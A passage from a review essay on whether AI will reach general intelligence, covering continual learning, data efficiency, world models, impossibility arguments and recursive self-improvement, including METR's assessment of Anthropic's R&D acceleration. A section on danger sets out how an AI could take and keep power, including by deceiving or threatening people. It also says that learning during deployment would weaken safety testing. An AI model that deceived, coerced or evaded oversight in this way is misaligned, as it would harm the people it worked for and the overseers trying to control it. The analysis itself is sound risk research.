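O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, measured the damage on a small scale. They invented twenty facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C, and trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on them one after another. When the training repeated each fact in only two formats, the model at the end answered 1% of questions about the first 19 facts correctly. Using 24 varied examples of each fact raised this to 46%. A further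 experiment showed that whether the model retained an earlier fact depended on how the researchers taught the later facts, while how they had taught the earlier one made no clear difference.

Forgetting was often incomplete. When the model failed every question about a fact, it usually still assigned the sentence stating that fact a higher probability than it had before training, so better methods might recover some of what seems lost. But a score of 46% after twenty facts is poor for a system that would need to learn thousands. *CLaaS* (2026) also cites a 2025 finding that forgetting gets worse as language models grow.

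O'Neill and colleagues also put the relevant fact in the untrained model's prompt, and the model then answered 91% of questions correctly, by a more lenient standard. The usual substitute for continual learning uses the same idea, giving the model good notes instead of changing its weights. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes a system that turns feedback on each job into short written lessons and retrieves them when relevant. This avoids both forgetting and the new round of safety tests that every change to the weights requires. One model's notes can also help a different model, whereas a person's experience is hard to copy.

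*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tested this approach on realistic office work. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks, each with five assignments that build on one another. In one task, the agent compares two versions of a chip design, diagnoses a bug, adapts the fixes, prepares a security review, and writes a notice about faults in chips already sold. The agent keeps its notes throughout and must pass each assignment to reach the next, with one chance to correct a failure. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished all five in 23.3% of the tasks.

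These scores are weaker evidence about learning than the test's name suggests. To pass, an agent had to satisfy every item on a checklist that averaged 27 items, and assignments it never reached counted as failures. Opus 5 passed 86% of the first assignments. Of the later assignments it reached, it passed 66%, 69%, 85% and 70%, so it did not get steadily worse as past work accumulated. But the later assignments were harder, and the agent reached them only on tasks that suited it, so these percentages don't show whether the notes helped. The test's designers recommend checking this by erasing the notes between tasks and seeing whether the score falls, but they did not report that comparison. The harness clearly mattered, since the same six models averaged 28% in one harness and 17% in another.

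Notes work best for knowledge that people can put into words, such as a client's preferences. They work less well for skills that take practice, and a model can read only a limited number of them at once. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight ways of updating a model, mainly using the small Qwen3-8B, and found none that did well at everything. One method, which rewrote the model's instructions, improved its answers to financial questions by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of that gain when it moved on to biology. Another method, which retrained the weights while keeping the model close to its earlier behaviour, kept all three tested skills at or above their starting level. But when the researchers used it to teach the model recent changes to Wikipedia, the model's score on facts that had not changed fell by about half.

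*Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that notes and compaction will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027. The ARC-AGI-3 results fit that prediction so far, since better memory settings raised scores sharply. *Are we in a continual learning overhang?* argues that lasting learning in the weights may also be closer than people assume. But none of these studies follows an agent for months, when the human employee's advantage should be largest.

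### How much experience does a machine need?

A reasonable estimate is that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, though the number varies widely between families. Most have heard fewer than 100 million by the age of 13. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, which are words or word fragments. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 27 trillion words, more than 270,000 times as many as most children have heard by 13.

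The online essay *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* makes a similar comparison using the video game StarCraft II. DeepMind's AlphaStar played the equivalent of 60,000 years of games against itself to reach the top league. Even a professional who had played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have had only 23 years of practice, so people learn the game more than 2,500 times faster. The essay argues that more data can't make up for this, because many skills, such as psychotherapy or closed-door negotiation, are hardly ever recorded, and because situations change. Some leading players thought AlphaStar's results levelled off because opponents who met it repeatedly learned how to beat it, while it could not learn from them.

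One reply is that children learn from much more than words. LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the eyes send the brain roughly 2 million bytes a second. That comes to about 10^14 bytes, close to the size of all the text used to train Qwen3. LeCun uses this figure to argue that text contains too little information about the world, but it also weakens the claim that children learn from very little data. But the figure probably exaggerates what sight contributes, because blind children also learn to speak and reason.

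Others reply that evolution did some of the training in advance. The human genome holds less than a billion bytes, far too few to store much knowledge about the modern world, though possibly enough for a very good method of learning. If so, the brain's advantage is real, but that means a better method exists, and engineers might find one.

A third reply is that models learn slowly only during training. Afterwards they can often pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt or a little trial and error, as GPT-6 Astra did on ARC-AGI-3. A company also trains a model once and can then run many copies, whereas every human lawyer has to go through law school. Slow training is therefore a much smaller handicap than the ratio of 270,000 suggests, provided that enough data exists. It remains a serious problem for skills with few recordings and no realistic simulator, including many physical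 skills.

### Predicting the physical world

LeCun argues that the method behind language models doesn't carry over from text to the physical world. Text consists of separate symbols from a fixed list, so a model with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens can give each one a probability of coming next. A model can't do the same for every possible frame of video because there are too many. Even a small colour image of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers, each between 0 and 255, so the number of possible images has more than 470,000 digits.

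A simple video model therefore makes a single best guess for each pixel. If a pen balanced on its tip could fall either left or right, the guess with the smallest average squared error is the average of the two outcomes, a faint blur on both sides that matches neither outcome. The model also wastes computation on details that nobody could predict or would need to, such as the movement of every leaf on a tree.

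LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts a summary of what comes next and ignores the individual pixels. Training reduces this error:

error = distance between P(E(x), a) and E′(y)

- x is what the system sees now, and y is what it sees later.
- E and E′ are encoders, networks that turn a piece of video into a list of numbers summarizing it.
- a is an action, such as a movement of a robot's arm. Systems that only watch videos leave it out.
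- P is the predictor, which estimates the later summary from the present one and the action.

The encoders can omit the leaves, because a summary without them is easier to predict. But they could also give every video the same summary, which would reduce the error to zero without the system learning anything. Designers prevent this by adding a penalty for summaries that vary too little, or by making E′ a slowly updated copy of E. A finished system chooses between actions by predicting the summary that each would lead to, then picking the action whose predicted summary is closest to the summary of its goal.

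In 2025 Meta, where LeCun then worked, trained a JEPA model called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video, then on only 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then control robot arms in unfamiliar laboratories, where it picked up new objects and put them somewhere else in 65–80% of attempts. This supports LeCun's claim that a system can learn a lot about the world by watching and then needs little practice, though moving objects is much simpler than running a kitchen.

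Modern video generators also avoid the blurring problem, because they produce one possible future at a time instead of averaging them, so the pen falls clearly to one side. It is still unclear whether the generators understand what they show. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that the best models did only slightly better than chance on IntPhys 2, Meta's test of whether models can tell if events in a video are physically possible. Results on ARC-AGI-3 don't settle the question either, because its coloured grids are made of the separate symbols that LeCun thinks language models can handle.

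Driverless cars show that machines can cope with at least one messy physical environment. Waymo's cars gave more than 14 million rides in 2025 with nobody in the driver's seat. In a study of 56.7 million miles, the company's researchers found about 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than they would expect from human drivers. However, the cars use laser sensors, detailed maps and advice from remote staff in situations the software can't resolve, and they drive only where Waymo has prepared the service. LeCun often points out that a teenager, by contrast, learns to drive in about 20 hours.

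Homes are harder because every one is different and a robot has to touch things. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot that could tidy kitchens and bedrooms it had never seen, though it did not always succeed. Another company, 1X, began taking orders for a $20,000 household robot that October, and planned to have human operators guide it remotely through chores it had not learned. A panel convened by AAAI (2025) had concluded in March of that year that nobody could yet build a robot with human-level skill across a broad range of tasks, though it saw no intrinsic obstacle to building one.

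### Outside the training data

Marcus's main technical objection predates language models. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) summarizes the version he published with Ernest Davis in 2019, which holds that recognizing statistical patterns is not enough for robust, compositional generalization, the ability to combine familiar parts correctly in unfamiliar ways.

In the 1990s Marcus demonstrated the problem with a simple task. He trained a small network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even ones, which all end in 0. A person who sees these examples and is then given 1111 will answer 1111, but the network tended to answer 1110. The part that produced the last digit had learned separately from the rest, and only from examples where the right answer was 0. The network fitted its training examples perfectly without learning the rule "copy the number".

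Today's language models easily copy strings they have never seen, but Marcus believes the same weakness returns in harder problems. In June 2025 he publicized a study by Apple researchers that used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs one at a time without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The leading reasoning models solved small towers, but their accuracy collapsed on larger ones. Giving them the procedure for solving the puzzle did not help.

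Solving a tower of *n* discs takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves, so ten discs need 1,023. A model that got each move right 99.9% of the time would write out the ten-disc solution correctly only 36% of the time. Critics also pointed out that the models could write a short program to solve a tower of any size. The collapse may therefore reflect occasional errors adding up more than an inability to understand the rule. Marcus could fairly answer that a system that has mastered a rule shouldn't make those errors, just as ordinary software doesn't.

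The stronger versions of the objection have held up poorly. According to the StarCraft essay, published in November 2025, no language model had ever produced a correct and novel idea in any academic field. A year later, AI had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. Part of the improvement comes from models that write and run programs, which fits Marcus's long-held view that AI needs explicit rules. But the resulting systems are still much more general than those he was criticizing.

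The sceptics have a better argument about reliability. Khoja and Hiscott report that GPT-5 made up answers to more than 30% of the questions on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts that models take without internet access. Anthropic's models made up far fewer, so developers can reduce the problem. But many jobs require a very low error rate, and a person who has to check every answer may save little time. In unfamiliar work that no program can check, models still make mistakes that a competent employee would not, as Epoch AI found when it gave them tasks from its own staff's work.

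### Planning far ahead

LeCun has also argued that errors must ruin any long piece of work by a language model. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, and the model can't recover, the chance of staying on course for *n* tokens is (1 − *e*)^*n*. With an error rate of one in a thousand, a model would stay on course for 1,000 tokens 37% of the time and for 10,000 tokens less than once in 20,000 attempts.

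The arithmetic is right, but the assumption that models can't recover from mistakes is wrong. Reasoning models often notice a mistake and go back, and they now reach correct answers after very long chains of reasoning. METR's results also don't fit a constant risk of fatal error. On METR's curve, GPT-5 succeeds at half of the tasks that take people 2 hours 17 minutes and at 24% of tasks four times as long. With a constant risk, the second figure would be about 6%. Part of the gap arises because some long tasks happen to be easy for models, so it doesn't prove that GPT-5 was good at recovering.

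Sceptics also doubt that AI can plan at several levels, as long projects require. Someone travelling from New York to Paris first decides to fly, then how to reach the airport, and only later how to get out of the chair. Language models can write plans like this but have more trouble carrying them out. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* tested agents on chains of tasks in a simulated Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it, and applying the renamed label to an email. A small model trained on examples from a stronger one finished 40% of three-step chains, 20% of five-step chains and 7% of ten-step chains.

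A model that couldn't plan but got each step right 74% of the time would have finished 40%, 22% and 5% of the successively longer chains. Errors on individual steps could therefore explain most of the decline, although the single-step tasks don't fit this pattern, because the model completed only 60% of them. If this explanation is right, planning may improve as models become more reliable, without a separate breakthrough. The strongest models can already do much longer tasks than this small one. GPT-6 Astra, for example, can finish software tasks that take a person a working week. There is far less evidence about projects that last for months and whose goals change along the way.

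### Breakthroughs or ordinary engineering?

Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary engineering to solve most of these problems, including vision, hearing, speed, hallucination and even intuitive physics. Khoja co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, which scored GPT-5 at 57%. He and Hiscott sort the remaining advances by size: ordinary engineering, "standard breakthroughs" on the scale of the first reasoning models in 2024, and paradigm shifts on the scale of the network design behind all language models. They think only continual learning, on which GPT-5 scored zero, is likely to need a breakthrough, and they expect a standard one to be enough.

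Their evidence is mostly the speed of recent improvement. On part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, the score rose in 15 months from 43.8% for GPT-4o to 70.8% for GPT-5. The human average is 88.9%. On MindCube, which tests memory for spatial layouts, the score rose from 38.8% to 59.7%. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% on the AGI definition by the end of 2028, and 80% by the end of 2030.

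Their forecast for reasoning has held up well. They blamed the remaining failures on ARC puzzles mainly on perception and expected ordinary engineering to fix them, and within about a year models had solved nearly all of the puzzles. Their forecast for physics is weaker, because they were hoping general progress would help on a test where models had barely beaten chance. The definition also leaves out physical skill, so a model could score above 95% without being able to control a robot.

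Sceptics often cite AAAI's survey, from the same 2025 report, as evidence on the other side. In it, 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Of the survey's 475 respondents, about 20% were students, 67% gave a university as their main affiliation, and 19% worked in corporate research. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. About 55% answered those on reasoning and 31% those on robots and other embodied AI, so the 76% is probably a share of considerably fewer than 475 people. Those most interested in AGI may also have been more likely to answer the question about it.

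The result is good evidence that many researchers doubted a particular method, but not much evidence of when they expected AGI. Khoja and Hiscott also think AGI requires a breakthrough, so they could have agreed with the majority, yet Khoja thinks AGI will more likely than not arrive within a few years. The question also did not cover danger.

A new survey would have to define "current approaches" carefully, because reasoning models were months old when AAAI published its report, and the leading systems now also have better memory, tools and training on long tasks. Respondents would have to weigh the Riemann proof and the ARC-AGI-3 scores against Epoch's finding that no model met its standard for ordinary staff work. The survey would be more informative if it asked separately whether larger models alone would be enough for AGI, which new ideas are still needed, and how long those ideas will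 take. It could also repeat a 2025 question about reasoning, to which 62% of those who answered said that reaching human level would require at least half of the techniques to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules.

### Which gaps matter for danger?

Since 2025, models have become much better at learning unfamiliar rules within a session, solving new problems with checkable answers, and working towards a goal for days. They have made less progress, or at least less measured progress, in retaining what they learn, learning physical skills from little experience, and exercising reliable judgement over months.

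AI can help a person do serious harm even if none of the remaining gaps closes. A model can find a flaw in a power company's software without learning from experience, and how slowly it was trained makes no difference once training is over. The agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did so without robot bodies. Unreliability also matters little if the attacker can try again.

To take and keep power by itself, an AI would need to retain what it learns as well as have good judgement. It would have to keep adapting for months as people learned how to stop it, much as players apparently learned to beat AlphaStar. Keeping good notes might let it do some of this. Without capable robots, it would also need people to run power stations and replace broken chips. That would give it a reason to keep people alive but wouldn't guarantee that they stayed in control, because it might get them to do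 the work by paying, deceiving or threatening them.

Letting models keep learning after deployment would close the best-known gap, but it would also make safety tests less reliable. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, explains that government testers examine a fixed model, and their results remain valid until the developer's next update. If the weights changed with every conversation, a model that passed its tests in January could behave differently by March, and each customer's copy might change differently. An agent that keeps notes for a year poses a milder version of the same problem, although people can read the notes.

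## Can it be proved that machines will not reach general intelligence?

Engineers may add the abilities that AI still lacks, as they have already added several. A few researchers make the stronger claim that AGI is impossible or that no machine could reach it by learning. If one of them had a sound proof, the argument for near-term danger would fail at its first step, however impressive next year's models were.

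### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who tries to build a human-like AI in ideal conditions. Dr. Ingenia can collect error-free examples of human behaviour, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it, and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Van Rooij and colleagues also grant that the mind is a kind of computation, so a program that behaves like a person must exist. They ask whether Dr. Ingenia can find one in a realistic amount of time.

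The standard for success is very low. Dr. Ingenia needs a program A for which

probability that A(s) is human-like ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

- s is a situation, written as a string of n bits, and A(s) is what the program does in it.
- |B| is the number of possible behaviours, and |B_s| is the number that a person might show in situation s. Dividing the second by the first gives the success rate of random guessing.
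- ε(n) (epsilon) is the margin over guessing. It may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n, such as 1/n³.

If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours suit a situation, a random guess is right 1% of the time, and the program only has to do slightly better. Its length also can't exceed a limit, K.

The proof connects this task to an abstract puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. A computer produces strings of bits, each string labelled 0 or 1. Either some short, fast program gives the right label every time, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The solver has to determine from samples which is true. Hirahara (2022) proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* that this puzzle is NP-hard. This means that a fast method for solving it would give one for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, including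 many scheduling and code-breaking problems. Computer scientists generally assume that no such method exists, and the argument depends on that assumption.

1. Suppose there is a fast method for learning human behaviour.
2. Give it samples from the puzzle, with the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours".
3. Test the resulting program on new samples. Repeat the process many times and keep the best program.
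4. If the best program beats a coin toss, a perfect short program exists. If it doesn't, there is none.

The learning method would therefore solve the puzzle quickly, which contradicts the assumption. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that nobody will build a human-like mind this way in the next few decades, and that apparent successes are "decoys".

### What the proof assumes about the data

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that the proof substitutes the puzzle's strings for human behaviour. A method could learn human behaviour very well and still fail on those strings. The proof rules out only a method that can learn from every source of examples that a computer can generate quickly, and computer scientists already knew that no such method exists.

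Human behaviour is far more orderly than an arbitrary source; people's chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess. Guerzhoy compares overlooking this order to a mistake about logic puzzles. Finding values that satisfy a long list of logical conditions is NP-hard in general but easy when each condition involves only two variables, so anyone who calls a particular list intractable has to examine it first.

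He also shows that the same reasoning leads to false conclusions. If the situations are photographs and the behaviours are labels, it implies that no computer can learn to classify the pictures in ImageNet, a large image collection, but a neural network did this well in 2012. It also implies that no computer can learn to tell bright images from dark ones.

One possible defence of such a proof is that people with pencil and paper can carry out any algorithm, so some human behaviour must be as unpredictable as a secret code. Guerzhoy replies that people have too little working memory to do this in their heads, and that learning might become much easier if the training data included their written steps. Neither machines nor people could predict messages that someone had encrypted with a secret random key. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved human behaviour to be unlearnable, not that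 he has shown it to be learnable.

The length limit K is another weakness. In Hirahara's hard cases, the correct rule labels a string 1 if certain positions contain an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. If the rule uses the first and third positions, the label of 100 is 1 and the label of 101 is 0. A computer can quickly find such a rule by solving a set of equations, but it is hard to decide whether a much shorter program would do the same job. Written out in full, the rule needs about one bit per position, so a rule for strings a million bits long takes roughly 125 kilobytes. These cases are hard only if K is smaller than the full rule. Van Rooij and colleagues describe K as the engineer's computer memory, and an engineer could buy more. The argument could use other hard cases, since cryptographers design functions that should be impossible to learn even without a length limit, but it would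 then need evidence that human behaviour resembles those functions.

Van Rooij and colleagues also apply their result to existing products. They write that current AI fails even their low standard and that later systems will still be wrong in exponentially many situations. This is hard to believe of language models, which pick a plausible next word from a vocabulary of perhaps 150,000 tokens far more often than random guessing would. But the theorem is about situations that grow without limit, so no finite test can refute it. For the same reason, it can't show that AI will be unable to handle the situations a person meets in a lifetime.

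Children are a further difficulty for the proof, because they learn human-like behaviour, partly from examples. If the mind is a computation, a child's brain is a learning method that works. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that engineers would first have to discover what the brain starts with. That may be very hard, but they didn't prove that it is. As most researchers define it, AGI also only has to match people's results. DeepMind's AlphaZero, for example, mastered Go without studying any human games.

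### Are minds beyond mathematics?

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, restate an argument from their 2022 book. They hold that AGI is impossible whatever method engineers use. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, set out the book's premises, which in slightly condensed form are these:

1. The human brain is a complex system.
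2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain's cognitive workings in software.
3. Emulation requires a mathematical model that predicts how the system behaves.
4. Mathematics cannot provide such a model of a complex system.

"Complex" has a technical meaning here. A complex system evolves, depends on its context, never settles into equilibrium and has no fixed set of possible states.

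The 2026 essay supports the fourth premise with the idea of ergodicity. In an ergodic process, one case followed for long enough gives the same average as many cases observed at once. Landgrebe and Smith borrow a non-ergodic example from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round of a gamble multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average across all players grows by 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6) ÷ 2 = 1.05. But a player who wins half the rounds loses about 5% a round, because √(1.5 × 0.6) is about 0.95. If everyone starts with $100, a few extremely lucky players raise the expected average after 100 rounds to about $13,150, while the typical player has 52 cents.

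A machine-learning system trains on past examples, and good results on them guarantee good results later only if the later examples come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life is non-ergodic and never meets this condition.

The gamble is an awkward example for them because it is non-ergodic, yet a few lines of arithmetic describe it completely. They accept that it is much simpler than a real complex system, but then non-ergodicity alone isn't the obstacle. They would also have to show that human life has too few lasting patterns for a machine to use. A machine could still succeed without a guarantee, as people usually do when they learn from a past that differs from the future.

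Rapaport, who works at the same university as Smith, thinks the book shows at most that AGI is impossible in practice with the mathematics we know now. He also rejects the second premise, because human intelligence covers a range and a machine only has to get within it, by whatever means. By the book's standard, driverless cars would need the kind of reliability that mathematical proof provides, which no human driver has.

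### The replies on physics and benchmarks

A common objection to Landgrebe and Smith is that brains are physical objects and computers can simulate physics. The physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985 that a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Landgrebe and Smith reply that this is a conjecture, and that simulating a brain would require knowing the state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles and their surroundings. They are right that the principle gives engineers no practical method. But they also say that a complex system's behaviour is not uncomputable if somebody knows the equations and starting conditions. Their claim is therefore about what people can find out, which is much harder to settle by proof.

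Landgrebe and Smith add that even an exact simulation of a brain would follow only one path through an unpredictable world and could not forecast that world. This reply fails because the original brain has the same limitation. They define intelligence as the brain's ability to respond suitably to such a world without preparation, and an exact copy would have that ability too.

Other critics point to a theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function. Landgrebe and Smith answer, correctly, that the existence of a suitable network doesn't mean training will find it. However, evolution produced brains without a mathematical model of a brain or of the world. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the brain is entirely physical, so they need to explain why engineers can't also build something that works without first being able to model it. They argue that computers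 only run algorithms, and that algorithms implement models. But training, rather than developers, produces a language model's rules for conversation, and nobody fully understands the result.

The other objection is that AI already does well on tests of general ability. Landgrebe and Smith reply that many of the tests are unreliable. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark. OpenAI had examined 138 problems that a strong model could not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some of the flawed problems had tests that rejected correct programs, which makes scores too low. OpenAI also found that leading models could reproduce some of the solutions from memory, which makes scores too high.

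Landgrebe and Smith concede that bad benchmarks don't prove AGI impossible, but they predict that tests with fresh, hidden material will show that machines can't cope with anything absent from their training. The private games of ARC-AGI-3 come close to such a test, and GPT-6 Astra had finished nearly all of them a month before the essay appeared. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which followed in November, can't have been in the training data either. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that games and mathematics have fixed rules, unlike ordinary life. That is a reasonable doubt about how far current abilities extend, but it is a weaker claim than the one they set out to defend.

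### No free lunch

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) uses the "no free lunch" results of learning theory to argue that fully general learning can't exist. All learning methods make the same average number of errors on unseen cases when every possible problem counts equally, so a method that does better on some problems must do worse on others.

Suppose two forecasters record whether a lamp is on or off for three evenings and then predict the fourth. One predicts that the lamp will do whatever it did two evenings earlier, and the other always predicts the opposite. Each is right for eight of the 16 possible four-evening sequences, because every three-evening record can continue in two ways and each forecaster predicts one of them. Now suppose the lamp either stays the same every evening or switches every evening. Only four sequences are then possible, and the first forecaster is right for all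 of them, while the second is right for none.

Almost all the problems in the theorem's average have no pattern at all, as a blog post by the security company Pentera explains. For example, a rule might give a yes or no for every combination of 20 yes-or-no facts. Listing its answers takes 2^20 bits, or about a million, so there are 2^1,048,576 such rules. There are far fewer short programs than rules, and fewer than one rule in 2^50,000 has a program even 5% shorter than the full list. For nearly all the rest, the only way to know an answer is to look it up.

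Real problems are much more orderly, and engineers build assumptions that suit these problems, called inductive biases, into their systems. The network that succeeded on ImageNet, for instance, looks for the same small patterns in every part of a picture. The theorem also doesn't apply to Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, which gives simpler environments more weight, so some agents do better than others.

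*The Relativity of AGI* is right that a claim of general ability always assumes some range of problems. The usual definitions of AGI take that range to be the mental tasks that people do. The theorem also applies to people, who would learn no better than the contrarian if every possible problem counted the same. Yampolskiy, in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, accepts that humans are not general intelligences. If "general" has that strict meaning, AGI may well be impossible, but a machine could still match people at everything they do.

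### Would impossibility make AI safe?

None of these arguments deserves much confidence as a proof. Someone who gave them a 20% chance of being right could lower their estimate of the risk from AGI by a fifth, which is far too little to make a serious risk negligible.

Even a sound proof that machines will not reach general intelligence would leave other dangers, because a program can do great harm without behaving like a person or matching people at everything. The no-free-lunch theorem offers no protection, because an attacker needs a system that is good at attacking computers in this world, regardless of how it would perform in a world without patterns.

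Landgrebe and Smith, whose book is subtitled "Artificial Intelligence without Fear", make the best case for safety. Economies, armies and governments are complex systems too, so a machine that can't model such systems might fail to control them for long, which is some reason to doubt a lasting takeover. But generals have seized countries without a mathematical model of society, and a person who releases a virus doesn't need to predict what happens next, because the virus spreads by itself. Landgrebe and Smith also grant that language models are "very effective and efficient" at software engineering when people carefully review the output. A team of human attackers could do that review.

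## Could AI that does AI research bring a sudden jump in ability?

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he reasoned that such a machine "could design even better machines", leading to an "intelligence explosion", as Salvaggio (2026) recounts in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Many people who fear a catastrophe within a few years expect this kind of recursive self-improvement, which could take AI far beyond human ability before anyone had time to react.

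Good's argument has a gap. Each machine might be able to design a better one but take longer to do so than its predecessor did. Ability would then keep rising without an explosion.

### A model of the loop

Let *A* be the quality of AI software, measured by how much research a fixed set of computers can do while running it, and let *E* be the total research effort. Economists often model progress like this:

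growth rate of A = k × E^λ × A^(−β)

- λ (lambda) is the return on effort. Doubling the effort makes progress 2^λ times as fast. If λ is 0.7, progress becomes 62% faster rather than twice as fast, because researchers partly duplicate each other's work.
- β (beta) is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of quality divides the speed of progress by 2^β.
- k is a constant that sets the starting speed.

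Now suppose AI does all the research. Software that is twice as good does twice as much research on the same computers, so *E* rises in proportion to *A*, and *A* can take its place in the formula:

growth rate of A = k × A^(λ − β)

As the software improves, growth speeds up if λ is greater than β, stays steady if they are equal, and slows down if λ is smaller. Each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before.

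The table shows an example of each kind, starting from a doubling time of six months. That is realistic, since Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that AI training has become three to six times as efficient each year, which means its efficiency doubles every five to eight months. The last column adds a limit on computing power.

| | λ = 0.7, β = 0.4 | λ = 0.7, β = 1.0 | λ = 0.7, β = 0.4, limited computing power |
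|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second | 4.9 months | 7.4 months | 4.9 months |
| Third | 4.0 months | 9.1 months | 5.1 months |
| Fourth | 3.2 months | 11.2 months | 6.7 months |
| Fifth | 2.6 months | 13.8 months | 8.8 months |
| Ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | 28 months | 15 years | 12 years |

Without a limit, quality in the accelerating example would become infinite after 32 months, which is impossible. Genewein and colleagues call this pattern hyperbolic growth and expect friction to turn it into an S-shaped curve long before that point. The practical dispute is therefore about how much AI would improve during a fast stretch before progress levelled off.

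Computing power is the most obvious source of friction, because researchers need chips to run experiments. A thousand brilliant researchers sharing one computer would spend most of their time waiting for it. In the last column, effort rises with software quality until effort reaches four times its starting level, when the computers are fully occupied. After that, better software adds no more effort, but ideas still get harder to find, so the acceleration ends after two doublings.

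Buying more chips raises the limit. If computing power grows steadily, software growth eventually settles at λ/β times that rate. If computing power for research doubled every year, the software in this example would end up doubling about every seven months, which is fast but no longer accelerating. More efficient software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. However, Davidson (2026) points out in *Updates from METR report* that some algorithms may only work at a large scale, and small experiments might never find them.

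### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best evidence on whether the loop has started comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for 11 weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined the company's internal data, including scores for unreleased models. METR took no payment for the work.

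Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement used Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index.

| METR's estimate | Speed compared with the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
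| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95% interval understates the uncertainty because, as *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains, it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models. Most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well, so the benchmarks alone are compatible with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling.

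METR suggested two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic is now moving at twice its old speed, AI alone would have made it about 1.8 times as fast. If the true speed is 1.4 times the old one, AI alone would have made it only about 1.3 times as fast.

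Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind these judgements, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said the details could help other developers speed up. Salvaggio notes that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to appear to be progressing quickly. But it also had a reason to play down the acceleration, because governments were considering limits on this kind of progress. In August the company had told the public that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of two, while one indicator in its private report implied a factor of 1.97, by METR's calculation. METR kept control of its conclusions, so although the redactions make them hard to verify, they give little reason to suspect bias in either direction.

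The assessment surprised some close followers of the subject. In the spring, Todd had thought, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that AI was making researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress by much. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's findings as a sign that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. But METR reported that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers saw early signs of such contributions, according to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

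METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But METR thought those models might have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

### Did AI cause the speed-up?

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, as an explanation. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and METR thought causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025.

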